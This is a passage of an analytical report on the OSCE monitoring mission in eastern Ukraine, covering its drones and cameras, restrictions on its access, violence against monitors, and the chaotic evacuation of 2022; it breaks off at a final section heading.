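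Hug called the shooting down of two long-range drones a direct attack on the OSCE's mandate, as quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE mission concerned about attacks on its drones in Donbas*. Both sides had accepted the OSCE's right to fly, so these attacks broke the Minsk agreements. The obvious motive was to hide forbidden weapons. Commanders may also have feared that the enemy was secretly watching the drones' video, a concern that a Ukrainian officer described to Dorn in 2017. The officer's remark does not prove that this happened, but soldiers who believed it had reason to worry.

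The mission could not defend its drones. It published videos of some attacks and sent small drones to look for large ones that had crashed, with mixed results. Otherwise it mostly replaced the drones it lost.

### Sixty patrol reports a day

By 2016 the mission was receiving up to 60 patrol reports a day, along with images from satellites, cameras and drones. It had bought the equipment before it had enough image specialists to interpret the images and compare them with the patrol reports.

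In response, the mission set up an Information Management Cell, staffed by image analysts, mapping experts and database managers. The OSCE's five-year study dates the cell to 2017. Giardullo and colleagues date it to 2015 or 2016, and Peško's account of the mission's work in 2016 describes it as already in place, so the earlier date is more likely. The OSCE may have meant the year the unit became fully staffed.

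In 2018 the mission added a Technical Monitoring Centre in Kyiv, which received live video from the cameras around the clock. Its operators cut clips of ceasefire violations, sometimes hundreds in a day. To staff this work, the mission converted some field monitor posts into technical ones.

A third project was a digital mapping system that would combine patrol reports and images. The mission began introducing it in 2019, but in 2021 Wittkowsky still listed access to older information as work to be done. This gap was serious because the mission checked storage sites against its own earlier records.

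Collecting everything in one place also makes a leak more damaging. The mission had no formal levels of secrecy, such as "secret" or "top secret". It controlled access by limiting who could open each electronic folder. The files that ARD's journalists obtained in 2018 included camera locations, which either side could have used to aim lasers or rifles at the cameras or to place mortars out of their view.

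Wittkowsky thinks the mission should have decided how it would use each tool before buying it. The mission had little chance to do so in the summer of 2014, when governments were pressing the OSCE for quick results, but it had less excuse by the time it was buying its twentieth camera.

### What a new mission could use

A ceasefire in today's war would be much harder to monitor. The front line is more than 1,000 km long, over twice the length of the old contact line, and both armies have become far better at attacking with drones and at disabling them. In *Enabling Peace*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Kemp (2026) proposes several layers of equipment that cover each other's gaps. Satellites and long-range drones would watch areas far behind the front. Cameras on masts or tethered balloons would cover crossing points, and patrols would carry small drones. Radar would track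 aircraft and ships.

Kemp suggests surrounding stores of withdrawn weapons with sensors that detect anything moving in or out. The old mission had to send patrols back to count the weapons, and could not tell what had happened between visits. Sensors would detect movements between visits, but they would not supply the baseline information that the mission never received.

The newest proposal is to detect explosions from the vibrations they send through the ground and the air. These reach different sensors at different times, and analysts can work out the explosion's position from the delays. Sound travels about 340 metres a second in air, so if one sensor picks up a blast ten seconds before another, the blast was about 3.4 km closer to the first. With several sensors, only one location fits all the delays. Dando, Egeland and Schutte (2025) report in *Widening the ceasefire toolkit* that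 the Norwegian research institute NORSAR has used such methods to detect and locate artillery and missile strikes in Ukraine over very long distances. Dando and Egeland work at NORSAR, so they are describing their own institute's results.

These sensors would avoid some of the problems with the old mission's equipment. They work at night and in fog, and engineers can bury them or place them far from the front, where soldiers cannot easily shoot them. Dando and colleagues also suggest using fibre-optic cables to detect footsteps and vehicles near borders or weapons stores. Kemp points out that somebody would have to dig trenches for these cables close to the front. Locating an explosion does not by itself identify who caused it, since a shell may land many kilometres from the gun. Kemp thinks combining these data with recordings from short-range acoustic sensors could help.

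Kemp wants to protect a new mission's drones by banning all other drones from the buffer zone, giving the monitors clear markings and reserved radio channels, and counting attacks on their equipment as ceasefire violations. The Minsk Memorandum already banned other drones, and both sides ignored it. Counting attacks as violations would help only if violations had consequences, so Kemp also calls for a joint military commission to follow them up. He draws on Hug's warning in *Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification and the Use of Technology* (2024) that more information "does not automatically lead to greater compliance".

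More sensors would also produce more data than the old mission handled. Kemp suggests an analysis centre, possibly in a third country, that both sides could use and trust. Artificial intelligence would help to summarise the material, and digital watermarks would help to expose faked images. He thinks reporting every burst of rifle fire would be unworkable. According to Swissinfo, Verjee and Sticher would likewise aim the technology at significant violations. Reporting less would make the output easier to use, but the parties would have to agree on what counts as significant, and in Minsk they never agreed on a definition of a violation.

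None of these authors wants to replace the monitors. In the United Nations study *Exploring the Use of Technology for Remote Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification*, Grand-Clément (2022) sees technology as support for people, above all in dialogue and calming tensions. Monitors can ask a resident when the shelling started or persuade two commanders to hold their fire while a crew repairs a pipe, which a camera cannot do. Wittkowsky adds that patrols with civilian specialists were better at talking to residents, which made people more willing to accept the mission. He bases this on the mission's experience and says nobody evaluated it systematically.

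Staff also have to fly and repair the equipment and interpret its data, so a more technical mission would need fewer people, with different skills. Kemp suggests making the balance between people and machines a bargaining point, so that a side that objects to either advanced sensors or large numbers of monitors should accept more of the other.

Kemp also cites Verjee's warning against relying too heavily on sensors. If the parties come to treat recordings as the only real proof, they may refuse to answer for anything that a monitor saw but no machine recorded. They would then have even more reason to attack the equipment. Verjee argues that the parties already see such attacks as a less risky way to resist monitoring than confronting the monitors themselves, and that they may also use them to test how the mission reacts.

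## Access denials and what they revealed

In 2020 the mission counted almost 850 restrictions on its movement, about 96 per cent of them in non-government-controlled areas, according to Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year* (2021). The mission generally took a refusal as a sign that somebody had something to hide. This inference was more reliable in some places than in others, depending on how often guards at each place turned patrols away.

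### At the checkpoint

A patrol usually had to wait at a checkpoint while a guard checked its documents, wrote down the licence plates and perhaps called a superior. The mission accepted a short wait as routine. If the guard refused to let the cars through, the monitors could call an officer of the Joint Centre and wait for an answer.

Calling the Joint Centre sometimes got monitors past a refusal. The OSCE's *Restrictions of SMM's freedom of movement and other impediments* (2017) describes a Ukrainian commander who refused to let monitors into a weapons storage site on 12 September 2016. They got in 35 minutes after calling the Centre. That November, a patrol passed the armed formations' checkpoint at Verkhnoshyrokivske, north-east of Mariupol, after 37 minutes. But when Ukrainian soldiers turned monitors away from a compound in Aslanove, the Centre's officer stopped answering the phone.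 At Staromykhailivka, on the edge of Donetsk, a Russian officer from the Centre who was accompanying a patrol could not get it past the guard.

The monitors could also call senior figures in the armed formations. UNIAN quoted a mission official as saying that such a call had usually been enough to gain access. Then guards in the Donetsk region began to demand an unspecified authorisation, and for a week the monitors could not reach anyone senior.

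If a patrol could not get through, it turned back, and the mission published the place, the time and the guard's explanation. The OSCE (2021) reported that on 31 December 2021, guards in the Luhansk region refused passage near Zolote at 09:10 and near Molodizhne at 11:05, citing the mission's safety both times.

### Denials, conditions, delays and detours

The mission sorted restrictions into four types, which the OSCE's *Restrictions to the SMM's Freedom of Movement and Other Impediments* (2021) defines:

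- a denial kept monitors out of an area or off their planned route;
- conditional access meant that they could proceed only if they accepted an escort, for example, or showed their national passports;
- a delay was a wait longer than the mission considered reasonable;
- "other impediments" were mostly interference with drones and cameras.

Conditions on access could hinder monitoring almost as much as denials. On 19 March 2016, members of the armed formations escorted a patrol to four places on the Russian border. Escorts and delays could warn people at the border that monitors were coming, according to the OSCE's *Restrictions to SMM's freedom of movement and other impediments*, which covers the first half of that year. Anyone who had a patrol's plan would also have known which weapons to move. In the same six months, guards demanded to see the plan 68 times and refused passage when the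 monitors would not show it.

That spring, guards at two crossing points in the Donetsk region also began asking for national passports. The monitors refused, and the dispute led to 50 restrictions in about six weeks, 20 of them denials.

Delays at checkpoints were often short, but they used up daylight, and a trip to the border could involve several checkpoints. On 3 March 2020 a patrol waited about 30 minutes at Verkhnoshyrokivske, according to Ukrinform's *Invaders continue to restrict SMM's freedom of movement in occupied Donbas* (2020).

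Guards sometimes offered patrols a detour instead of refusing them outright. Ukrinform's *Invaders continue to restrict SMM's freedom of movement in eastern Ukraine* describes how guards in Kozatske closed a paved road to a patrol and directed it to an unpaved one. Safety rules no longer allowed patrols to use unpaved roads, so the offer amounted to a refusal. The restriction also kept monitors out of many places where no guard stopped them. In 2017 about 75 per cent of the designated weapons storage sites were accessible only over unpaved ground.

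Even monitors who reached a storage site did not always see all of it. UNIAN reported that in December 2017 an armed man kept monitors out of part of a compound that held withdrawn heavy weapons. In November 2020, monitors found the gate of another site locked and nobody there to open it.

Some people also refused to talk to the monitors. In the first half of 2017, the mission could not confirm civilian casualties on more than 20 occasions because hospital staff would not share information. Many said they needed permission from those in control of the area. The mission left such refusals out of its statistics for early 2016 because they were hard to count.

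### The reasons guards gave

Guards usually cited orders, mine clearance, a military exercise or operation, the monitors' own safety or, from 2020, quarantine.

Monitors could check some of these explanations on the spot. On 22 January 2020, a guard near Petrivske cited orders and "ongoing special operations" while civilian cars crossed in both directions, according to Ukrinform's *Militants restrict SMM's freedom of movement in Donbas* (2020). If the operations had been too dangerous for the mission's armoured cars, they would presumably have been too dangerous for civilian cars as well. Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM reports on freedom of movement restrictions in Donbas* describes three armed men at Novoazovsk, near the Russian border, who turned back a patrol citing "orders from superiors" while civilian traffic kept moving.

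A guard in Oleksandrivske told monitors that there was no live-fire exercise nearby, but when they tried to drive on, he said that no vehicles could pass because of one. UNIAN, which reported this, also mentions a checkpoint where a guard said the area was closed to foreigners. Local cars were passing, which was consistent with his explanation, but the mission's mandate did not allow such a restriction.

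Some of the dangers that guards cited to deny access were real. Guards at Zaichenko repeatedly cited mine clearance, including on 16 and 17 November 2019, according to Ukrinform's *Militants continue to deny OSCE Mission full access in Donbas*. In the second half of 2020, the mission spotted about eight anti-tank mines in a field near the village and about 32 near the road to Pikuzy. It assessed that the mines belonged to the armed formations, so the guards' own side was responsible for at least some of the danger.

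Monitors learned nothing about the road when guards cited "orders from superiors", but this may often have been the true reason for turning them away. Between January and August 2016, armed men turned monitors away from Makariv Yar, on the Luhansk section of the border, 11 times. In late August, guards in the region began telling patrols that they had instructions not to stop them. The mission reached Makariv Yar on 1 September and made four more visits without trouble, so someone senior had evidently been able to open the road all along.

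### What the mission counted

The mission published its own figures, usually every six months. The table combines the reports already mentioned with the OSCE's *Restrictions of SMM's freedom of movement and other impediments* (2018) and a two-week count from early 2021 that Ukrinform reported.

| Period | Total | Government-controlled areas | Non-government-controlled areas | Between the sides, unclear or jamming | Denial | Conditional | Delay | Other |
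|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2016 | 692 | 99 | 552 | 41 | 56% | 23% | 13% | 8% |
| Jul–Dec 2016 | about 490 | about 150 | about 330 | 10 | 62% | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| Jan–Jun 2017 | about 480 | almost 120 | over 360 | – | 67% | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| Jul 2017–Jun 2018 | 758 (about 310, then about 450) | 72 | 662 | 24 | 64% | 11% | 6% | 19% |
| Jan–Jun 2020 | 655 | 22 | 630 | 3 | 85% | 4% | 9% | 13% |
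| Jul–Dec 2020 | 193 | 11 | 179 | 3 | 69% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 25 Jan–7 Feb 2021 | 22 | 1 | 21 | – | – | – | – | – |

The OSCE gives two totals for the first half of 2020, 655 and 659. The lower one fits better with "almost 850" for the year. The percentages for that half add up to more than 100 because the OSCE's figures for the four types sum to 725, which is more than either total.

The periods are not strictly comparable because the 2020 counts leave out drone jamming, which the mission had previously included. All the counts leave out roads regularly closed by mines. The early 2021 rate would produce about 290 restrictions in six months, but it is based on only two weeks, which is too short to show a trend.

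Restrictions fell by about 70 per cent in the second half of 2020, while the number of patrols in eastern Ukraine fell by only 26 per cent. Restrictions fell more sharply largely because patrols went less often to the places where guards refused them, so a count of refusals is a poor measure of access unless it is compared with the number of attempts. Only 4 per cent of all patrols in the east met a restriction, but 61 per cent did in the southern part of the Donetsk region held by the armed formations. Patrols met 108 restrictions at the Verkhnoshyrokivske checkpoint in the first half of the year and three in the second half, when it stayed closed.

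### Restrictions by Ukrainian forces

Ukrainian forces usually accounted for a much smaller share of the restrictions on monitors' access. Hug, the deputy chief monitor, said in June 2016 that those in control of the areas outside government hands had restricted his monitors six times as often as Ukrainian forces had, the Ukraine Crisis Media Center reported. For the first half of 2016 as a whole, the ratio was 5.6 to 1, according to the final figures.

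The gap then narrowed, and in December 2016 the mission met more restrictions in government-controlled areas than outside them, the only month that year when it did. Ukrainian forces were particularly restrictive about withdrawn weapons. In the second half of 2016 they hindered checks 83 times, compared with 38 times for the armed formations, and turned monitors away from one holding area on eight consecutive visits.

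The monitors' nationality was part of the reason for the denials. In November and December, Ukrainian soldiers refused access to weapons sites six times after patrols declined to reveal their members' nationalities. At two sites, they let monitors in only if none of them were Russian.

Ukrainian soldiers also hid forbidden weapons in some cases. On 9 May 2016 they kept monitors out of a compound in Dmytrivka where, a few days earlier, the mission had seen six howitzers that should have been further from the front. At another compound, a soldier told monitors, "Today is not a day for visitors." Soldiers refused a patrol entry to a third compound, at Khlibodarivka, and the monitors then saw six howitzers on their way to a nearby railway line.

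Restrictions also need to be compared with the number of attempts. In the first half of 2017, the two sides restricted a similar number of weapons checks, 60 in government-controlled areas and 66 outside them. But the mission had made more than three times as many visits to sites in government-controlled areas, so each visit there was less than a third as likely to be restricted. By late 2020 the difference was much larger. In the Donetsk region, the mission recorded six denials from 1,727 patrols in government-controlled areas, or one in 288, and 83 denials from 861 patrols outside them, or about one in ten.

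### The closed crossings of 2020

On 21 March 2020, guards of the armed formations began repeatedly turning monitors back at crossings into the part of the Donetsk region that the formations held. The same began in the Luhansk region two days later. Guards variously cited quarantine and the need for permission from senior members, according to one of the OSCE's reports from that year.

The quarantine cited for the denials was at least partly genuine. The mission had begun moving staff to government-controlled areas on 20 March, and from 3 April it sent many of them home. The armed formations also closed their crossing points to civilians. In the second half of the year, civilians could use only one in the Donetsk region, Olenivka, and only on Mondays and Fridays. Near Zolote, in the Luhansk region, guards let the mission through when nobody else could pass.

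But the restrictions continued after the mission had adopted strict precautions, and they also stopped almost all movement between the non-government-controlled areas of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions. This split the mission into three parts, one in each of these two areas and one in government-controlled areas. Monitors could not patrol routinely from one part to another. The two parts in non-government-controlled areas ran short of staff and of administrative and logistical support.

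The effects differed by region. Between the first and second halves of 2020, patrols in non-government-controlled areas fell by 43 per cent in the Donetsk region but rose by 5 per cent in the Luhansk region. The mission brought some people back in July, with 62 returning to the Donetsk region on two days and 22 to the Luhansk region on two others.

The mission's success rate at crossing the contact line in the Donetsk region rose during the year because it made fewer attempts, and the number of successful crossings fell. In the first half of the year it succeeded in 144 of 313 attempts, or 46 per cent. In the second half it succeeded in 123 of 152, or 81 per cent.

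### Advance notice as a courtesy

For these crossings, guards required the monitors to show negative COVID-19 tests, let guards disinfect their vehicles or give advance notice. In its 2021 reports, the mission described this notice as "a temporary, COVID-19 related courtesy". By calling it a courtesy, the mission protected the principle that monitors had a right to cross without permission. Decision 1117 did not require them to notify anyone.

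The armed formations had wanted advance notice of patrols for years. In May 2017 the mission learned of guidance telling their guards to refuse unannounced patrols. The following month, a Russian officer at the Joint Centre said the Donetsk guidance no longer applied. But in November 2019, guards at Shevchenko turned a patrol back because "their superiors were not informed", according to Ukrinform's *Militants four times restricted SMM's freedom of movement in Donbas*.

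Announcing a crossing reveals less than handing over a patrol plan, because it need not include where the patrol is going next. But guards may come to treat the announcement as a requirement. Ukrinform's *Occupiers delay OSCE SMM members near Stanytsia Luhanska, trying to 'inspect luggage'* describes guards who said their superiors had not told them about a crossing. The guards would therefore let the monitors pass only if they allowed a luggage search or showed diplomatic passports. The monitors refused both and got through after 98 minutes.

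Notice did not guarantee passage either. In 2021 the mission was still announcing its crossings in advance, a temporary courtesy that had long outlasted the first months of the pandemic. On 31 December, guards refused two crossings, both of which the mission had announced. Another OSCE report from that year lists denials and delays even though the mission had announced every passage.

### What a refusal was evidence of

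In its 2016 report, the mission concluded that it could "only assume" that any deliberate restriction was meant to conceal something. Hug said more strongly that the purpose was "to hide certain actions and to blind" the mission, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM facing systemic obstacles by terrorists in Donbas*.

In several cases, monitors were denied access at or near places where heavy weapons were seen. On 17 February 2016 an armed man kept monitors out of a shooting range at Buhaivka, in the Luhansk region. Aerial images the next day showed 12 howitzers there that should have been withdrawn. In November 2017 monitors outside a compound near Khrustalnyi could see nine multiple rocket launchers, but a guard would not let them approach. Guards near Manuilivka once closed a road, citing training. The mission had seen about 15 howitzers in the area nine days earlier.

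However, the mission selected these cases because it had found weapons, and it did not list the refusals after which a drone found an empty field. Patrols also often went to places that already looked suspicious, for example by following fresh tank tracks, so weapons would have been common beyond those checkpoints even if the guards had stopped patrols at random.

An observer can't judge how much to infer from a refusal without also knowing how often guards refuse when they have nothing to hide. Suppose a patrol visits 100 checkpoints, and banned weapons lie beyond 20 of them. If guards refuse the patrol 60 per cent of the time at those 20 and 5 per cent of the time at the other 80, there will be 12 refusals at the first group and four at the second. Since 12 of the 16 refusals are at checkpoints with weapons beyond them, a refusal raises the chance of weapons from 20 to 75 per cent.

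The next table keeps everything the same except how often guards at the innocent sites refuse.

| Refusal rate at innocent sites | Refusals where there are weapons | Refusals where there are none | Chance of weapons after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| 30% | 12 | 24 | 33% |
| 60% | 12 | 48 | 20% |

In the last row the observer has learned nothing from the refusal, because the chance of weapons was already 20 per cent. A commander who wants to hide howitzers can therefore tell his guards to turn patrols away from empty fields as well. He loses little by this if refusals carry no penalty. A genuine quarantine also makes refusals uninformative, since it closes roads regardless of what lies beyond them.

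In southern Donetsk, where 61 per cent of patrols met restrictions, a refusal was probably weak evidence about any particular village unless guards refused even more often where there were weapons. In government-controlled parts of the region, where denials were rare by late 2020, a refusal gave the mission more reason to ask what was different about that road on that day.

Monitors could recover some of the lost information by comparing restrictions at the same checkpoint over time. When shooting around Avdiivka and Yasynuvata increased in mid-March 2016, restrictions in Yasynuvata became frequent, with 36 between 18 March and 4 June. During an Easter truce in that period, the mission recorded only one, a compulsory escort. The change suggests that the restrictions were related to the fighting, though guards may also have been keeping monitors out of danger.

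### Publishing, protesting and trying again

Starting in 2020, the mission issued separate spot reports about blocked crossings, in addition to its daily and half-yearly reports. One from late 2021 cites 13 earlier spot reports from the same year.

Because the mission published its figures, governments could cite them. Ukrinform's *Kyiv demands Moscow stop intimidating OSCE observers* (2017) reports that Ukraine's foreign ministry used them to accuse Russia of concealing its role in the war. The ministry also called on Russia to stop closing areas to monitors, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine demands OSCE SMM access guarantees for all Donbas territories*. The same OSCE report had recorded almost 120 restrictions in areas that Kyiv controlled. In October 2021 Daniela De Ridder, a German politician and the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's Special Representative on Eastern Europe, called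 for an end to new restrictions, according to the Assembly's *OSCE PA Special Representative on Eastern Europe decries restrictions placed on monitors* (2021). Vindobona's *Ukraine Crisis* reports that the European Union urged Russia to have all restrictions lifted shortly before the 2022 invasion.

Quiet protests sometimes achieved more. The mission repeatedly raised the passport demands in the Donetsk region with the Joint Centre, and they stopped after 9 May 2016. The Centre also got about 40 restrictions, roughly one in 12, lifted in the first half of 2017. After the Centre's Russian officers left that December, the mission took such problems directly to the armed formations. Restrictions rose from about 310 in the second half of 2017 to about 450 in the next six months, mainly because of new obstruction near the border in the Luhansk region. The chief monitor and the OSCE's chair both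 raised the 2020 restrictions in the Permanent Council, but the OSCE found that nobody eased them.

Drones and satellites could sometimes show what lay beyond a closed checkpoint, as at Buhaivka, but not how many wounded a hospital had treated. To learn that, the monitors had to go back and try again. Repeated attempts seemed to work for a while at the border, where the armed formations restricted 82 of the mission's 253 visits in the first half of 2016, 40 of 408 in the second half, and 18 of almost 400 in the first half of 2017. Over the following 12 months, however, the mission met more than 150 restrictions there. In the second half of 2020, guards in the Luhansk region still refused access on 32 of 55 border visits.

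## Violence and pressure against monitors, and the staff detained in 2022

Guards who turned a patrol back rarely hurt anyone, but working for the mission could be dangerous. Armed groups abducted eight monitors in 2014, an explosion killed a paramedic in 2017, and Russian shelling killed a Ukrainian employee in 2022. Three other Ukrainian employees were arrested in Donetsk and Luhansk that April and remain in Russian prisons as of December 2026.

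### Twelve weeks without immunity

Officials of international organisations usually have immunity in the country where they work, so local courts cannot try them for what they do as part of the job. The mission's monitors had no such immunity in Ukraine from 22 March 2014, when they began arriving, until 13 June, when the OSCE's agreement with Kyiv took full effect. In the OSCE's five-year study, Lisa Tabassi, who headed the organisation's legal office, calls that pace "remarkably swift" because Ukraine's parliament had to ratify the agreement.

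If a monitor had injured someone during those weeks, the OSCE might have had to pay, and its lawyers could not say how such a claim would work. Ukraine also had no formal duty to give the monitors special protection until it signed the agreement on 14 April. Tabassi mentions two partial substitutes, a 1973 convention and Austrian law. The convention obliged Ukraine to act against anyone who attacked an internationally protected person, but only after the attack. Austrian law gave the monitors that protected status because the OSCE had appointed them in Vienna, but the law applied only in Austria.

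When the immunities took effect, armed groups that rejected Kyiv's authority were already holding eight monitors, and they kept the monitors for about two more weeks.

### The abductions of 2014

The mission had some warning that armed groups might detain its monitors. In late April 2014 an armed group in Sloviansk held a German-led team of military inspectors for a week. The inspectors were working under the Vienna Document, an OSCE agreement that lets states inspect one another's forces, and were not part of the mission. Afterwards the mission began sending the same monitors to the same areas, hoping that the men at the checkpoints would get to know them. But new checkpoints appeared every day, and armed men held some patrols at gunpoint, sometimes for hours.

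On 26 May the mission lost contact with four monitors from its Donetsk team, who came from Denmark, Estonia, Switzerland and Turkey. Three days later it lost contact with four from the Luhansk team, who came from Germany, the Netherlands, Russia and Spain.

The OSCE's study is inconsistent about how long the two groups were gone. One passage gives 31 days for the Donetsk group and 26 for the Luhansk group, while another gives 32 days for both. According to press releases from the time, the Donetsk group was released on 26 June, 31 days after the mission lost contact with it, or 32 if the first and last days both count (OSCE, 2014). The figure of 26 days is wrong, because the Luhansk group was released on 28 June after "exactly one month" (OSCE, 2014), or 30 days.

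The captors made no apparent demands, so the OSCE treated the case as an abduction rather than a hostage-taking. Mark Etherington, a deputy chief monitor who was in Donetsk, contacted the armed groups there through connections from the talks over the inspectors in Sloviansk. Hug, the other deputy, worked through his contacts in Kyiv, and the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini appealed on television. Burkhalter, the OSCE's chair, raised the matter with President Putin and Ukraine's foreign minister in Vienna. The study dates that meeting to 24 July, almost four weeks after the monitors were free, but the correct date is probably 24 June.

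Heavily armed men brought the first group of monitors to a hotel in central Donetsk and handed them over to their OSCE colleagues. Alexander Borodai, the self-proclaimed prime minister of the Donetsk People's Republic, called the release "unconditional", The Moscow Times (2014) reported. He said that a rebel leader in the neighbouring Luhansk region had been holding them, according to RFE/RL's *OSCE Observers Freed In Ukraine*. He told reporters outside the same hotel two days later that "we have released eight", the Kyiv Post reported.

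Borodai took credit for the releases but blamed someone else for at least the first abduction. Both claims may be true. The OSCE describes the armed groups at the time as fragmented, with little or unclear central control, so a local commander could have seized the monitors and more senior figures could have persuaded him to release them. The mission therefore could not assume that the men at every checkpoint would honor one leader's promise of safety.

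Flight 17 came down less than three weeks after the second release, in the area where the abductions had taken place. The mission used the contacts it had made during the negotiations to help investigators reach the wreckage. It also began to prepare its staff better. From the autumn of 2014, new monitors took a course with the Austrian armed forces that included an exercise on how to behave after capture. The mission bought more armoured cars, hired security staff and improved its medical evacuation arrangements.

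### The explosion of 23 April 2017

Stone, an American, was on a routine patrol in the part of the Luhansk region held by the armed formations when the explosion hit his armoured car. It killed him and injured two monitors.

The OSCE reviewed its own procedures and asked the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, an independent body that investigates possible breaches of the laws of war, to examine the site. The forensic experts sent by the commission concluded that someone had placed an anti-vehicle mine indiscriminately on a road that civilians used, which violated international humanitarian law. In its summary of the findings, the OSCE does not say who laid the mine. Placing it there was a violation whether or not the mission was the target, because any heavy vehicle on the road could have set it off.

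For five months the mission sent no new monitors to the east. A new rule confined patrols to hard surfaces, which made it harder to repair cameras beside dirt tracks. The mission tried to compensate with more remote sensing, but its long-range drones did not fly again until 11 months after the explosion.

The rule also cut monitors off from some people near the contact line. Villages with unpaved roads often lacked basic services, and many of the residents who stayed were elderly. Apakan, the chief monitor, granted case-by-case exceptions so that patrols could keep visiting some of these villages. Friedrich and Mackiewicz consider such visits essential for establishing the facts about violations and understanding their context, so the mission gave up some accuracy for safety.

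The internal review led to a task force on security, and in April 2018, after four years in a war zone, the mission adopted standard procedures for planning patrols and assessing their risks. Later that year, it began developing a method for comparing a task's importance with its danger, to help patrol leaders decide whether a trip was worth making.

### Governments that wanted bold patrols

Mission leaders also faced contradictory demands from governments. Some wanted night patrols, small bases near the front and a constant presence around water plants and power lines. The OSCE found that some of the states publicly calling for such work were also "highly protective of their own nationals."

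Governments that kept their seconded monitors off dangerous patrols had an understandable reason. A night patrol near a water plant produced information for all 57 OSCE states, but if a monitor died, only that monitor's government would have to answer for it at home. A government could therefore support the patrol and still prefer that another country's monitors go on it. When several governments held their monitors back, more of the danger fell on monitors from less cautious countries and on the Ukrainian language assistants, who had no seconding government to keep them off a patrol.

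The monitors had reasons to be cautious beyond their own safety. Friedrich and Mackiewicz argue that governments tolerate fewer deaths in a civilian mission than in a military one, and that further deaths could have ended the mission. Patrols that avoided dangerous roads might have missed a few violations, but they reduced the risk of a second fatal explosion that might have sent most of the monitors home.

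People often suggested giving the monitors light weapons to make them safer and discourage violations. A former member of the mission's leadership asked Friedrich and Mackiewicz what use a gun would be "if they have to go up against artillery". Guns would not have helped against the mine in 2017 either. In 2014, they might have deterred a small group at a checkpoint, but they might also have turned an abduction into a gunfight. Friedrich and Mackiewicz prefer to keep monitors unarmed and have separate armed troops ready to respond to violations. No OSCE state offered such a force for the Minsk ceasefire, and Russia could have vetoed it.

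### Crowds at the hotel

Most of the hostility toward monitors caused no injuries. Olga Scripovscaia, who led the Donetsk team from 2015, recalls in the OSCE's study that residents accused the mission of doing nothing and of favouring one side. Some obstructed patrols or protested outside the mission's office and hotel. They wanted the monitors to stop the shelling, which an unarmed mission could not do. Much of this anger was probably genuine, as Scripovscaia describes people who had lost relatives and homes.

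In October 2021, protesters gathered outside the hotel in Donetsk where the monitors lived and demanded the release of Andrei Kosyak, a member of the armed formations in the Luhansk region. Ukrainian troops had captured him near Zolote. The mission suspended its patrols from the city for safety reasons and later resumed them.

The monitors could not give the protesters what they wanted, because they had no authority over Ukraine's prisoners. But the mission could pass a message to Kyiv, and its absence from Donetsk would worry governments that could press Kyiv to act. The armed formations controlled the city, and a crowd could hardly have stayed outside the monitors' hotel without the formations' permission. The formations could still describe the protest as the work of ordinary citizens, which would have been harder if their own guards had closed the roads.

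A crowd at the monitors' hotel could stop every patrol from leaving, not just close one road to one patrol as a checkpoint guard could. The mission was vulnerable to this because its monitors lived in a city controlled by people they were monitoring.

### No working evacuation plan

The OSCE acknowledges that the mission had no evacuation plans when fighting began in 2014. Duncan Spinner, a British military veteran who later ran its operations, concluded in 2015 that it still had no adequate plan for a Russian invasion. Miller and Liechtenstein (2022), in *Inside the OSCE's Botched Withdrawal from Ukraine*, report that he and others tried to write one but met resistance from Vienna. Another international employee told them that the OSCE had received an updated plan in December 2021 and ignored it.

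The OSCE's spokesman disputed this account. He said that security staff had visited Ukraine twice in early and mid-February 2022 to update existing plans, and that the secretary general, Helga Schmid, had warned ambassadors on 17 February that the risk of violence was growing. But the OSCE's confidential inquiry, dated September 2022 and later leaked, largely supports the critics. AFP's *OSCE’s ‘chaotic’ Ukraine evacuation put staff at risk* quotes its finding that the mission lacked an "up-to-date and operational evacuation plan". About a month before the invasion, staff were ordered to destroy their preparatory work and stop planning, to avoid "creating panic" in Ukraine.

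The disagreement among OSCE governments helps explain the order. Some had been asking for withdrawal plans since late autumn 2021, while others, along with the OSCE's chair and Secretariat, wanted to keep the mission in place or strengthen it. The inquiry found that the mission could hardly prepare to leave without exposing itself politically. A leaked evacuation plan would have looked like a prediction of war, and after 2018 the mission had good reason to expect leaks. But that risk justified restricting access to the plan rather than destroying it.

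Several governments then withdrew or moved their monitors without co-ordinating the decision with the mission's leaders. By 16 February the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Denmark and Albania had withdrawn theirs, and the Netherlands had moved its monitors to areas under Kyiv's control, according to IWPR's *OSCE Mission Pulls Staff from Eastern Ukraine* (2022). AFP also reported that Sweden had announced a partial withdrawal. The mission had 689 monitors on 7 February, but only 488 international staff when Russia invaded on 24 February.

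### Convoys for international staff

Managers first told everyone to shelter where they were or gather at their local base. The evacuation order came 14 hours after the first missiles. In a statement published by the OSCE, Schmid said she was temporarily evacuating "all international mission members".

The evacuation took ten days. Staff in central and western Ukraine drove to Moldova and Romania. Those in the areas held by the armed formations could not safely cross the front, so they drove east into Russia. They went through the Uspenka border crossing to Rostov and on to Sochi, then flew to Turkey. They left 43 armoured cars in Russia, dozens of them in a railway station car park.

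The evacuation plan did not include the mission's 478 Ukrainian employees. On the evening of 25 February, one of them asked whether local staff could join a convoy in private cars with their families. A manager replied the next day that under OSCE rules only international staff could be evacuated to another country. Some employees in Donetsk learned that their colleagues were leaving only when a local cameraman rang to ask whether he could film the cars.

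Managers told some Ukrainian staff that they could follow the convoys at their own risk, with no promise of help at the border, and dozens got out this way. Men aged 18 to 60 could not, because Ukraine had barred them from leaving the country. On 1 March Russian shelling killed Maryna Fenina, a Ukrainian employee, in Kharkiv while she was getting supplies for her family.

Tabassi told Miller and Liechtenstein that international organisations, including the United Nations, generally do not evacuate local employees from their own countries. She said the secretary general had "a lot of room for interpretation" in deciding how to help them. The OSCE says it relocated many Ukrainian staff and gave some of them shelter or vehicles. It also says that others chose to stay and that the authorities in Donetsk and Luhansk refused to co-operate.

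Most of these obstacles arose after the invasion. In January, when the mission could still cross the contact line, it could have offered employees in Donetsk and Luhansk a temporary posting in western Ukraine. The OSCE also knew from experience what might happen to people who stayed behind. When its Kosovo mission withdrew in March 1999, it left its local employees there, and attackers harassed or expelled some and killed others.

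The departing staff also left files behind in Donetsk and Luhansk. The OSCE wiped some emails and other electronic files remotely, but patrol plans, maps and some personnel records remained. The leaked inquiry warned that this material could lead to the persecution of local staff.

### Closure and arrests

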